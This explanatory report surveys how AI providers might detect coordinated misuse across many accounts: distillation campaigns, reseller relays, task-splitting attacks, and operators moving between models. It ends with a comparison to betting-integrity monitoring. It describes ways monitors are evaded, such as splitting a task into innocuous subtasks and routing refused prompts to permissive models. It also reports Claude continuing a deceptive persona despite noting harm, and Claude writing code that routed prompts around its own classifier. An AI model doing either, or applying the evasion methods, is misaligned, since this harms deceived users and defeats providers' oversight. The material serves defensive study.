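# Detecting coordinated AI misuse from usage patterns across many accounts

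## What coordinated AI misuse is and why single conversations do not show it

Coordinated AI misuse is the use of AI models for a harmful or forbidden purpose, spread across many accounts, conversations or companies so that no single exchange looks harmful. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example prompt. It tells the model that it is "an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights grounded in real data, with the complete reasoning behind them. An ordinary office worker might send the same prompt, but it is similar to ones Anthropic had seen repeatedly and at scale. When variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability, Anthropic considers it clear that someone is collecting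 the answers to train another model.

Distillation is training one model on another's outputs. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. Distillation is illicit when a company does it covertly and against the terms of the provider, the company that developed the model and offers access to it. A campaign here means a set of requests that serve one harmful aim, often sent from several accounts, and the operator is the person or organisation that controls those accounts. In 2026, Anthropic attributed several illicit distillation campaigns to rival AI companies.

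Anthropic names three hallmarks of a distillation campaign: massive volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most valuable for training a model. A reader might suspect the third from a single message, since the data-analyst prompt asks for full reasoning. Volume and repetition become visible only after someone has gathered many messages together, and how hard that is depends on how the messages came in.

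### How people reach a model

The most familiar way to use an AI model is through a chat account, where a person signs up with the provider and types into a website or an app. Programs use the application programming interface (API) instead, sending requests and receiving answers with a secret key that identifies the paying account. One API key may serve a single student or an application with a million users, none of whom has an account with the provider.

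A customer can also use a model through a host, a company such as a cloud service that runs other developers' models. The customer's account is then with the host, so the provider may know much less about who is using the model. Aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one connection, add another layer between the user and the model.

Resellers pass their customers' requests to a provider through accounts the reseller controls, often without permission. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, although the American companies that make them ban their use in China. Such resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take payment in yuan, and forward each request through accounts registered abroad.

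*80,000 relay servers help users in China…* (Markovic, 2026) explains that a relay server pools AI accounts and issues its own keys to customers. The provider sees only the relay. Several strangers can therefore share one account, and one customer's requests can be spread across many accounts. The latest version of the common relay software also turns ordinary subscriptions into API access, which makes it harder to tell a person chatting from a program sending requests. The security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and its count later passed 80,000.

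New accounts are also easy to create. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an attempt by a China-linked group to use a public script that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. The script supposedly also handles the CAPTCHA and text-message verification. Anthropic reported that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder.

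*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, lists much the same routes: the providers' own APIs, cloud hosts, aggregators that automatically obscure details about the user, and the resellers' relays, which the trade calls "transfer stations". The agencies regard the use of many routes as a deliberate way to avoid detection at any single point. They also describe automatic failover, in which software switches to another route when one is blocked.

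Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. When a person runs such a model on their own machine, no company receives their requests or has a record of them.

### What a single-conversation monitor does

A single-conversation monitor judges each conversation without looking at others. In the standard design, a language model reads the incoming request together with the conversation so far and scores it for suspiciousness between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the system refuses or flags the request. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses this design as its point of comparison.

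Some newer monitors read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while working, instead of the text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to read activations at every token (a word or piece of a word), using over a million labelled chunks of transcripts in which AI agents carried out tasks. The classifier caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in their test, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used a language model, Kimi K3, to read the text. They set the alarm to flag at most 5% of benign transcripts. Running the classifier on an extra processor reduced the system's output speed by only 0.6% in their test with 64 simultaneous users, so a provider can monitor everything this way.

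Monitors that review one conversation at a time are good at recognising a harmful conversation, but they can miss coordinated misuse because the evidence may be in hundreds of other conversations. A better monitor of this kind would assess each transcript more accurately, but it would still have only one transcript to assess. A cross-account monitor looks for patterns across conversations and accounts.

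### Three kinds of coordination

**Many accounts doing the same thing.** The data-analyst prompt is an example. Each account sends much the same request, and the operator uses many accounts to get more volume and to survive bans. The sign to look for is repetition, but plenty of innocent activity is repetitive too. A lecturer may give two hundred students the same template, or thousands of people may paste in a prompt that spread on social media. Identifying misuse therefore also requires some evidence that the accounts are connected and serve an aim the provider forbids.

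A user can split one harmful task into requests that each look harmless and may have little in common on the surface. *Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse spread over several sessions, gives a small example in which a user asks for a login form in one session and email-sending code in another. Web developers need both every day, but together they make up a good part of a phishing kit. A monitor that judges each session separately passes both.

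Brown and colleagues describe an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets around the world. A separate program broke the operation into small tasks that sounded defensive, such as mapping a system or validating credentials. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

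Brown and colleagues built an attack to measure how much splitting the work helps. They give the full goal to a supervising model, which writes narrow task descriptions that read like ordinary engineering work. It sends each description to a fresh copy of a stronger model, which gets no other information. One copy lists the files in a folder, another pulls the readable text out of a recording of network traffic, and a third extracts the web traffic from the same recording. A database stores the results until the supervisor can combine them. On a hard set of hacking exercises, the supervisor, gpt-oss-120b, solved none alone, but it solved between 36.7% and 40% when gpt-5.2 did the separate tasks.

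The researchers then ran the same monitor, with the same instructions, on this distributed attack and on an older one that splits the task within a single conversation. At modest false alarm rates, the monitor caught nearly every attack of the older kind but only 20% of the distributed ones. The monitor was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that was already dated, and a stronger one might pick up hints in the wording of the subtasks. But both attacks were tested with the same monitor, so the gap comes from how the attack was divided.

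One operator can use several companies' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude played the personas. A small model from another company suggested replies for the gig workers the studio hired to appear on video calls, and scored faces for attractiveness. An image-editing model made the profile pictures.

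The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude brought up the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, so Anthropic slightly overstates the point when it writes that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". The image company, however, could not tell from a request to tidy up a portrait that it was helping to run a fraud.

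This third arrangement is the hardest for a provider to deal with alone. A provider with perfect records of its own traffic can in principle find repeated prompts and reassemble a split task, but it cannot see a competitor's traffic. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed another China-linked group pooling Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single relay. The group used one of the two programs that, according to Markovic, were on most of the relays Team Cymru found.

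Real campaigns mix the three. The distributed attack that Brown and colleagues built is a split task, but its supervisor is a model that anyone can download. An attacker who copied the design could run the supervisor, the only component that has the whole plan, on a private machine where no provider would see it.

### Alerts and errors

An alert is a signal that something should be reviewed, not a finding of guilt, and most alerts in this field may well come from innocent activity. Four measures describe how well a monitor performs, and an example with made-up figures shows how they relate. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to harmful campaigns, and its monitor raises alerts as follows.

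| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts in harmful campaigns | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent accounts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

- The **base rate** is the share of all accounts that are in fact harmful: 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%.
- **Recall** is the share of harmful accounts that raise an alert: 80 in 100, or 80%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of innocent accounts that raise an alert: 999 in 99,900, or 1%.
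- **Precision** is the share of alerts that point to harmful accounts: 80 in 1,079, or about 7%.

When a monitor has respectable recall and a low false positive rate, thirteen of every fourteen accounts it flags can still be innocent, because innocent accounts are so much more numerous. Developers usually publish recall and the false positive rate, which they can measure on test data. How much of the reviewers' work goes to innocent customers depends on precision, the share of flagged accounts that are actually involved in misuse, and nobody can calculate that without some idea of the base rate.

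Detection figures also depend on what is counted. Alfano and colleagues report recall over chunks of transcripts. Brown and colleagues, when they test their own defence, count a whole campaign as caught once the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, but they count false positives by conversation. These figures can't be compared directly. The choice of unit can also make a monitor look more effective than it is. For example, a generous count would treat an operator with 300 accounts as caught after losing one, even though the operator still has the other 299.

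### Whether a warning can come first

Providers do not watch all models equally closely. A frontier model, one of the most capable available at a given time, can do the most damage in the wrong hands, and its provider has the most reason to guard it. Elsewhere there are low-scrutiny platforms, models and services whose use is little monitored, including models that people run on their own machines. An operator with a new method of misuse might sensibly try it out there before risking it where the guard is better. Such a small trial is a pilot. (It differs from displacement, in which misuse moves to another model or platform after somebody has blocked it or made it harder.)

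Someone might be able to notice a pilot on a low-scrutiny platform before the method reaches a frontier model. The nearest precedent is betting, where integrity services have long searched markets for rare, deliberate manipulation among many honest bets. They also have a long history of false alarms to learn from. For AI misuse, this kind of early warning depends on three conditions.

1. **Pilots have to happen.** If operators develop their methods directly on the frontier model, or arrive with a method that already works, there is no earlier stage to observe. It would also have to be a trial of the same method, close enough that a description of the one helps to recognise the other.

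2. **Somebody has to be able to see them.** This pulls against the first condition, since a platform attracts pilots partly because few people are watching it. A small host with thin records might still notice something if it looked. For a model on a private machine there is no such observer, and any trace would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from the tools an operator shares or the accounts it opens later.

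3. **The warning has to arrive in time.** Someone must notice the pilot, decide that it is more than a coincidence, and describe it to the frontier provider in a form the provider can act on, all before the operator moves. That interval may be short. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of one distillation campaign, the operator redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

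## Whether misuse is tried on weaker or less watched models first

The published cases give weak support to the claim that operators test their methods on less watched models first. Some operators did run tests, but in the clearest case the operator practised on the same platform it meant to attack. It is easier to document operators moving to models with weaker safeguards, or using several models at once for different jobs.

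The order of events determines which company could warn which.

| Pattern | What the operator does | Who could warn whom |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Runs a small trial, then uses the method in earnest | The company that sees the trial could warn the company whose model comes next |
| Displacement | Meets a block on one model and takes the misuse to another | The company that blocked it could warn the others |
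| Division of labour | Uses several models at the same time | Each company sees one part and could tell the others while the operation is running |

### Pilots

In September 2026 Anthropic described a pilot in which an unnamed AI lab tried to extract Claude's reasoning, the text the model produces before it answers. Anthropic shows users only a summary of this reasoning because it is valuable for training rival models. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would reveal the full reasoning. The vast majority failed. The lab then used the successful techniques in a larger distillation campaign.

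This was a true pilot, but the lab ran it on Claude, the model it meant to copy. The lab needed to know what would get past Anthropic's defences, and a trial on another company's model would not have shown that. Any method that exploits a weakness in one provider's safeguards probably has to be tested on that provider's models. But someone who wants to know whether a scam script persuades people, or whether a piece of software works, can practise on almost any model.

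Thousands of failed attempts at the same thing are unusual, so a trial like this could be detected if somebody connected them. Its volume would stand out less, because twelve thousand requests are few for distillation. Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, and the whole trial would have been 0.4% of that day's total. Anthropic does not say whether it noticed the trial while it was running or found it later, when investigating the larger campaign, so the warning sign may not have been usable in time.

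In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group observed hackers experimenting with AI agents alongside deliberately vulnerable test systems. This suggested to Google that the hackers wanted to make their attacks more reliable before using them. They were testing the attack on the victim's software, and Google does not report that they practiced with a weaker model and then used a stronger one for the actual attack.

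Anthropic saw similar preparation by a Chinese-speaking espionage group. The group had Claude look for flaws in network equipment, write code to exploit them and test the code on lab copies of the equipment. One of the group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Because the rehearsal took place on Claude, a frontier provider could see it.

Frontier providers can sometimes give the early warning themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform to sort social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. The operator was feeding Claude about 25 posts at a time and had started building a stock of more than 255 fake accounts. Anthropic considered the operation a pilot and found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real targets. According to Anthropic,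 a social media company usually sees an influence operation when the posts are already circulating, whereas an AI provider may see it while the operator is still choosing targets and writing the material.

### Displacement towards weaker safeguards

The clearest case of displacement involves Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai. Zhipu was already a heavy user of Claude, and in June 2026 it had over 3 million exchanges with Claude in ten days, mostly to clean up reasoning it had collected for training its own models. Later, before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, it tried to acquire the hacking skills of American models. Its researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises and set out to collect a leading model's solutions.

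Zhipu's employees began with Fable, the most capable Claude model open to the general public. Fable has extra safeguards against cyber misuse, and according to Anthropic these degraded the attack until Zhipu gave up. The employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to the leading model of another American lab, "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". They divided the work between the two, using the other lab's model to solve the exercises and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

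Anthropic has an interest in reporting that its safeguards worked, but the case is still stronger evidence than most because it includes the operator's reason for switching models. Zhipu tried the best-guarded model first, which is the wrong order for misuse of less guarded models to serve as an early warning. The useful warning would have gone from Anthropic to the other lab.

A platform can also move requests to another model automatically. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests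 Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator was back within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models. They also wrote a test that failed if the kind of prompt Claude normally rejects reached Claude. They had Claude write much of this code and described the work as a fix for excessive refusals.

Software like this moves misuse to other models one request at a time, so there may be no time to send a warning. The better-guarded provider also sees less of the problem. Anthropic could still see the developers working on the platform and the scientists asking for help with their writing, but the prompts it most needed to see were going elsewhere.

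In another of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in the weakest class of Claude models. Anthropic attributes this choice to the classifiers that block such work on its stronger models. It estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher switched to Haiku 4.5.

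Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in either case meant harm. If its account of the bird flu case is right, displacement did some good, because the work continued with a less useful tool. The benefit is much smaller when the alternative is another company's best model, as it was for Zhipu.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) connects an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 with the actor behind "A2Z", an operation that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. The actor may have moved to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT, or may have been using both all along. OpenAI could make the connection because Anthropic had published enough detail, but by then both companies had already acted.

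### Division of labour among models

The dating-app studio from the previous section, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-15001, gave three models separate roles from the start. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, roughly 94 for each of the 25,000 people Anthropic counted. The true number of people may be higher. Users swiped through a feed with about three AI personas for every real person and could not tell which was which.

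The real people were the studio's gig workers. For each of their matches, the other company's small model proposed three short replies. The worker tapped one, and this stopped Claude from answering automatically. The small model also moderated photos and voice recordings.

None of these models served as practice for another. The studio probably chose the small model because it was fast and cheap enough for short suggestions, although Anthropic does not give the reason. If the small model's provider had noticed the suggested replies in April 2026, the operation would already have been running at full scale, so the provider's report would have been useful to Anthropic but would not have given it advance notice.

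A consultant used Claude, a frontier model, to engineer a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. Anthropic says the consultant was probably working with the state intelligence service. The finished platform can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and it runs entirely on the customer's premises with local models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's part in the design work, but it could not switch off the platform.

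Operators also combine models because no single model does everything. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce false political news. Each batch contained 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. Claude does not generate images, so Anthropic thinks the prompts probably went to other companies' models. OpenAI describes a likely Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models.

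Chinese AI companies have a further reason to use several frontier models. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, they try to copy the best capabilities of each. A lab that appears first at one provider and then at another may therefore want something the second model does better. Calling the move displacement would require evidence that the first provider blocked the lab, and ideally some sign that the lab moved in response.

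### An operation that went ahead after a refusal

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that mixes these patterns. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The user already had a six-part plan, which included hostile comments from fake accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to advise on it.

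At the end of October the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, now under way. The report covered five of the six topics in the plan. OpenAI's investigators searched the open internet for a hashtag named in the report and found it on several platforms, often posted by accounts created in late October. The campaign had little effect. By late November none of the YouTube videos the investigators found had more than four views, and the most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. According to the user, the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

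The operators may have taken their plan to a model that would not refuse, but nothing in OpenAI's account shows that any AI model planned the Takaichi campaign. Other reports by the same user described wide use of mainly Chinese AI models running on the operators' own machines. One claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, open-weight models that anyone can download and run unobserved. OpenAI could not confirm this claim. The user also reported that 300 people in the province worked on such operations, and they could have finished the plan themselves.

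One of the operators' Pixiv accounts had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. This is evidence that the operators used different models for different tasks, and perhaps that they moved their image-making from OpenAI's models to others, but it doesn't show what happened to the plan after ChatGPT refused it.

The refused request would have made a good early warning. In it, the user named the target and described the tactics about two weeks before the status report. The request reached a closely watched provider because the user went there first. A company that doesn't look into requests after refusing them would miss this warning. The user later returned to the same service for help with the paperwork, which is how OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead.

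An operator who is refused or banned might not move to another model. After OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of another influence network, some of the network's X accounts kept posting, and the news site Philstar.com found them independently. Their posts might have come from another model or been written by hand.

### Why so little reported misuse involved the strongest models

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, presumably Zhipu's, none of the reported misuse involved Fable or the Mythos class. This is roughly what one would expect if operators start on lesser models, but several other explanations would also fit.

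Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. The simplest explanation is that the general public cannot use either model, so the lack of attempts is little evidence of how well their safeguards would hold up in open use. There is demand for restricted models. A Russian-speaking criminal, tracked as GTG-50020, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed.

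Fable is different because anyone can buy access to it. Its safeguards clearly turned Zhipu away, and the bird flu case fits the same explanation. Zhipu's move away from Fable is also an example of displacement, so strong safeguards and displacement can both be at work here. A block on Fable can cause the misuse that later appears on Opus. However, Anthropic launched Fable 5 during 2026, so operators could misuse it for only part of the reporting period.

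Many operators may also not have needed Fable. Anthropic writes that none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique, and the dating-app studio needed fluent conversation more than advanced reasoning. Models below Fable can also do serious work. One reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's classifiers did not block the work because the research was explicitly about weakening the virus.

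Finally, the report may omit misuse of Fable, either because Anthropic did not notice it or because the report presents only a selection of notable operations. In one example of how misuse can escape a provider's notice, Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals preparing to use a zero-day exploit, an attack on a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google concluded with high confidence that they had used AI to find the flaw and write the code. The script had textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google does not think the model was Gemini and does not name another. Either some provider failed to notice the work or the criminals used a model that no provider could watch. Google discovered the exploit from the code, without any record of the prompts.

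Limited access explains most of the Mythos result. One well-documented case supports safeguards and displacement as explanations for the Fable result, and Fable's short time on the market must also have contributed. The number of missed cases is unknown. The finding is encouraging about Fable's safeguards in a few areas, but it is poor evidence that operators practise on weaker models before moving to stronger ones.

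### Few documented moves up to frontier models

There are few documented cases of operators moving from an open-weight or lesser model to a frontier one. Anthropic's report contains no case in which an operator tried a method on an open-weight model and then brought it to Claude. The closest case is GTG-50020, a criminal who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model but was already using commercial models through stolen API keys. OpenAI's 2025 report describes a possible move in the opposite direction, by a group that used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm whether the group went ahead.

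Moves to stronger models within one company's range are better documented. The operator who redirected nearly half of a distillation campaign's traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours had been using an earlier one, so Anthropic already had records of the campaign. A provider that monitors its older and cheaper models as carefully as its newest could get some early warning this way, without information from anyone else.

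Operators also target two frontier providers in close succession. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, which was collecting Claude's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models, with the earliest observed activity in the first week of July. OpenAI linked part of this campaign to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. If the link is real, Moonshot sought hidden reasoning from both providers that summer. The published dates are too vague to show whether it developed its method on one provider before trying it on the other.

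At least one warning between frontier providers has helped the recipient find misuse. OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator who had returned to OpenAI's platform after earlier enforcement, and the tip led Anthropic to someone in Kenya who was using Claude to write political tweets in batches of exactly 50. The operation was already in progress when OpenAI shared the tip, and the tweets never reached a real audience.

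Upward moves may be more common than the few documented cases suggest. Frontier providers write most of these reports, and they would see only the finished method if an operator had practised on a private machine. In principle, a provider could look for operators whose prompts work from the first day, without the trial and error that the lab in the 12,000-request case went through. Such operators may have practised elsewhere, but there are other explanations. A Russian-speaking operator who used Claude to write propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic arrived with ready-made templates and standing instructions. Anthropic concluded that most of the planning had taken place offline, but people in an office may have done it without using another model.

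## How betting integrity services flag a suspicious market

In a fixed match, a player, referee or official has secretly arranged part of what happens, such as the result, the number of goals or a red card. Betting integrity services look for these matches on behalf of sports bodies and bookmakers. They rarely see the arrangement itself, but a fixer normally has to bet to make money from the fix, so the services study the betting.

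A hypothetical example shows why those bets are hard to hide. A fixer pays players €50,000 to lose and backs their opponents at odds of 4.00, which return a profit of €3 for every euro staked if the bet wins. The fixer must stake nearly €17,000 to recover the bribe, and about €67,000 to come out €150,000 ahead. In a minor league, that may be far more than bookmakers usually take on the match. The stakes appear in the bookmakers' records and also push down the odds, since bookmakers offer lower odds on outcomes that attract more money.

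In *Say It Ain't So*, Forrest, McHale and McAuley also weigh a fixer's costs against the benefits to work out which markets are most at risk. According to *Integrity at Stake* (Winkelmann, Vienken and colleagues, 2026), second- and third-tier football leagues are especially exposed because players and referees earn comparatively little while the betting markets are still large.

Some fixes leave no trace in the betting. The managers of the Italian club Catania fixed five matches to avoid relegation, which requires no bet. A fixer can also use illegal bookmakers, who do not give customer records to sports regulators, though the offers may still be visible. IFHA, the international federation of horse-racing authorities, reproduces an offer on an illegal exchange to bet nearly a quarter of a million dollars against a horse in Hong Kong, and describes the size as not uncommon.

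### Odds as probabilities

Decimal odds give the payout for each unit staked, including the stake. Dividing 1 by the odds gives the implied probability, the chance of winning at which the bet would break even in the long run. If a team's odds fall from 4.00 to 2.00 on the day of a match, its implied probability has doubled from 25% to 50%.

These percentages are a little too high because they include the bookmaker's margin. Suppose the bookmaker now offers 2.00 on the team, 3.50 on a draw and 3.80 on the opponents. The implied chances are 50%, 28.6% and 26.3%, which add up to 104.9% rather than 100%. Dividing each by 1.049 removes the excess and gives the team about a 47.7% chance. In-play odds, those offered during a match, can carry a larger margin, which averaged about 8.7% in the data that Winkelmann and colleagues used.

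A jump from 25% to almost 50% may have an innocent explanation. Injuries and line-up changes cause most movements before a match. The opponents might have left out their best striker, or they might be saving their energy because they have nothing left to play for. If the news is public, an analyst can find it and check whether the odds moved when it came out.

Betting on private news is harder to distinguish from match-fixing. IFHA gives the example of a team physiotherapist who knows that a star player will miss the next match. Someone who bets on this information may be breaking the sport's rules, and the odds may move as they would before a fixed match, even though nobody has fixed this one.

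Schneier (2010), in *Football Match Fixing*, quotes an account of a fraud analyst who was sure that a match was fixed. The away team would usually have had around a 30% chance of winning, but the odds implied about 85%, a drop from roughly 3.3 to 1.2 in decimal odds. News of a fix often leaks and other gamblers join in, so many of the people moving the price may have had no part in the fix, and the odds alone can't identify who did.

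### From an unusual price to a report

A service can only call a price unusual if it knows what price to expect. During a match the expected price changes with the score and the time left, so the service needs a forecasting model that updates as the match goes on.

Suppose goals arrive at random at a steady rate and average 2.32 a match, the figure Winkelmann and colleagues give for Italy's second division. The chance of three or more goals is then about 41%, equivalent to odds of 2.4 before the bookmaker's margin. If there are no goals by half-time, the chance drops to about 11% and the odds should rise to about 9. If bookmakers are still offering 4.00 then, the implied chance is 25%. The score does not explain the difference, so somebody may be betting heavily on goals.

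*Statistical Methods for Detecting Match-Fixing in Tennis* (Hatfield, 2019) sets out how a player's chance of winning a point on serve determines the chance of winning a game, then a set, then the match. For example, a player who wins 60% of points on serve should win about 74% of service games. The calculation can start from any score, so it gives an expected price throughout the match.

*Using statistics to detect match fixing in sport* (Forrest and McHale, 2019) describes monitoring systems that compare a statistical model's forecasts with odds on betting websites around the world in real time. The forecasts and odds should stay close because the forecaster and the bookmakers have the same public information. When they diverge, the model may omit something relevant, or some bettors may know something that is not public. Analysts then investigate and assess how likely it is that the match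 was fixed.

Analysts then measure how unusual the gap is. IFHA suggests starting with outliers, such as a change in odds of a size seen only 1% of the time, or a big offer to bet against a horse at an hour when such offers are normally small. The standard has to suit the market, since a stake that is ordinary for a cup final could be extraordinary for a youth match. Some systems grade matches by how suspicious they are. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting* (2024) describes one that sorts them into normal, caution, danger and abnormal.

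After checking for news and other innocent causes, analysts look at who placed the bets, which only the bookmakers' records show. A thousand regular customers staking €20 each can move a price as much as ten new accounts staking €2,000 each, but the second pattern is harder to explain.

Sportradar monitors betting worldwide. Its annual report, *Integrity in Action 2025* (2026), describes a case in which customer data mattered more than the odds. The main odds on a football match were stable, but in a small side market on corner kicks, several accounts that rarely bet on corners placed similar, unusually large bets within short periods. Sportradar's software flagged the pattern, and its analysts confirmed that the betting was suspicious. The company acknowledges that its analysts might have missed it without the software.

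Fixers know that bookmakers watch for suspicious bets, so according to IFHA they place smaller bets, use many accounts and spread the money over many bookmakers. They also recruit customers who have lost a lot of money, because bookmakers tend to give these customers higher limits and have less reason to suspect them. Someone who splits an AI misuse campaign across hundreds of accounts uses much the same method.

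An integrity service asks other bookmakers about a suspicious market because a fixer can spread bets across many companies. Someone who stakes €3,000 with each of 20 companies may look unremarkable to each of them, although the total is €60,000. The suspicion becomes much stronger if several companies find new or connected accounts backing the same outcome. Unusual betting at only one company may come from a single wealthy customer or a mistake in that company's odds.

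If the market still looks suspicious, the service reports it to the sport's governing body, and often to a gambling regulator or the police. Like any alert, the report does not prove a fix. In horse racing, stewards may still have time to speak to the jockey or trainer before the start.

### Sportradar and IBIA

The two best-known services collect evidence differently. Sportradar's Universal Fraud Detection System starts from odds and betting data across many markets. The International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA) is made up of licensed bookmakers, and its procedure starts when one of them notices suspicious betting among its own customers.

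| | Sportradar | IBIA |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a case | Unusual odds or betting patterns that software finds across many bookmakers | Usually an alert from a member bookmaker |
| What happens next | Analysts review the alert and its context | Other members check their own records, and IBIA's analysts review the case |
| Main advantage | Can notice price changes at bookmakers that share no customer data | Can examine the customers behind the bets |
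| Main weakness | Large honest stakes can keep the odds steady during a fix | Has no customer records from bookmakers outside its membership |

Sportradar's *Anti-Match-Fixing Detection* describes following the odds of more than 600 bookmakers and receiving account-level data on stakes from hundreds. IBIA has more than 90 member companies with over 200 brands. These companies cover more than 1.5 million sporting events a year and take more than $300 billion in bets.

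In practice the designs overlap. In January 2025 Sportradar launched an exchange where bookmakers share suspicions in real time, a method close to IBIA's. About 40% of IBIA's cases now begin with a partner, such as a sports body or a regulator, instead of a member's alert. A sports body may hear a rumour about a player before any bookmaker does, and the bookmakers can then check who bet on that player's matches.

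Both services also have commercial interests. IBIA represents the licensed betting industry, which benefits when people see licensed bookmakers as the safe place to bet. Sportradar sells sports data to bookmakers and provides its monitoring free to leagues and federations. Play the Game (2023) points to a conflict of interest when companies that supply data for betting also police it. IFHA complains that data companies often report several days after an event and pass on only highly suspicious cases. It wants regulators to employ their own betting analysts, but its members are racing authorities, which would presumably control those analysts.

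### What the alert counts measure

IBIA's *Sports Betting Integrity Report 2025* counts 300 suspicious betting alerts in 16 sports, including 110 in football and 74 in tennis. The annual total was 236 in 2021, 285 in 2022, 187 in 2023 and 232 in 2024. IBIA attributes the 29% increase in 2025 to wider coverage and better analysis, so the increase does not necessarily mean more fixing.

IBIA's *Q1 Integrity Report 2026* (2026) lists 70 alerts, and IBIA's *Q2 Integrity Report 2026* (2026) lists 76. Another 67 in the third quarter brought the nine-month total to 213, slightly below the 227 in the same months of 2025. Table tennis could account for most of the difference, since IBIA reported 22 alerts about it in the third quarter of 2025 alone.

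Three hundred alerts among 1.5 million events is one in 5,000. A rule that flagged the most unusual 1% of events would produce 15,000 alerts a year. IBIA's figure is much lower because it counts only cases that analysts still considered suspicious after review.

Sportradar counted 1,116 suspicious matches in 2025, down slightly from 1,128 in 2024. Football accounted for 618, basketball for 233, tennis for 78, table tennis for 65 and cricket for 59. Cricket had only 16 in 2024, and Sportradar attributes the increase partly to improved detection. The number of suspicious matches it identified with the help of AI rose from 436 to 682 while the total hardly changed, so much of that rise may come from a change in how Sportradar finds cases.

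Sportradar reports one suspicious match in 709, which implies that it monitored about 791,000 matches. However, its press release, *Sports Integrity Strengthens as Global Match-Fixing Declines in 2025* (2026), refers to more than a million events. Sportradar cautions that it does not monitor every sport or competition in the same way, and the rate may exclude some of those events.

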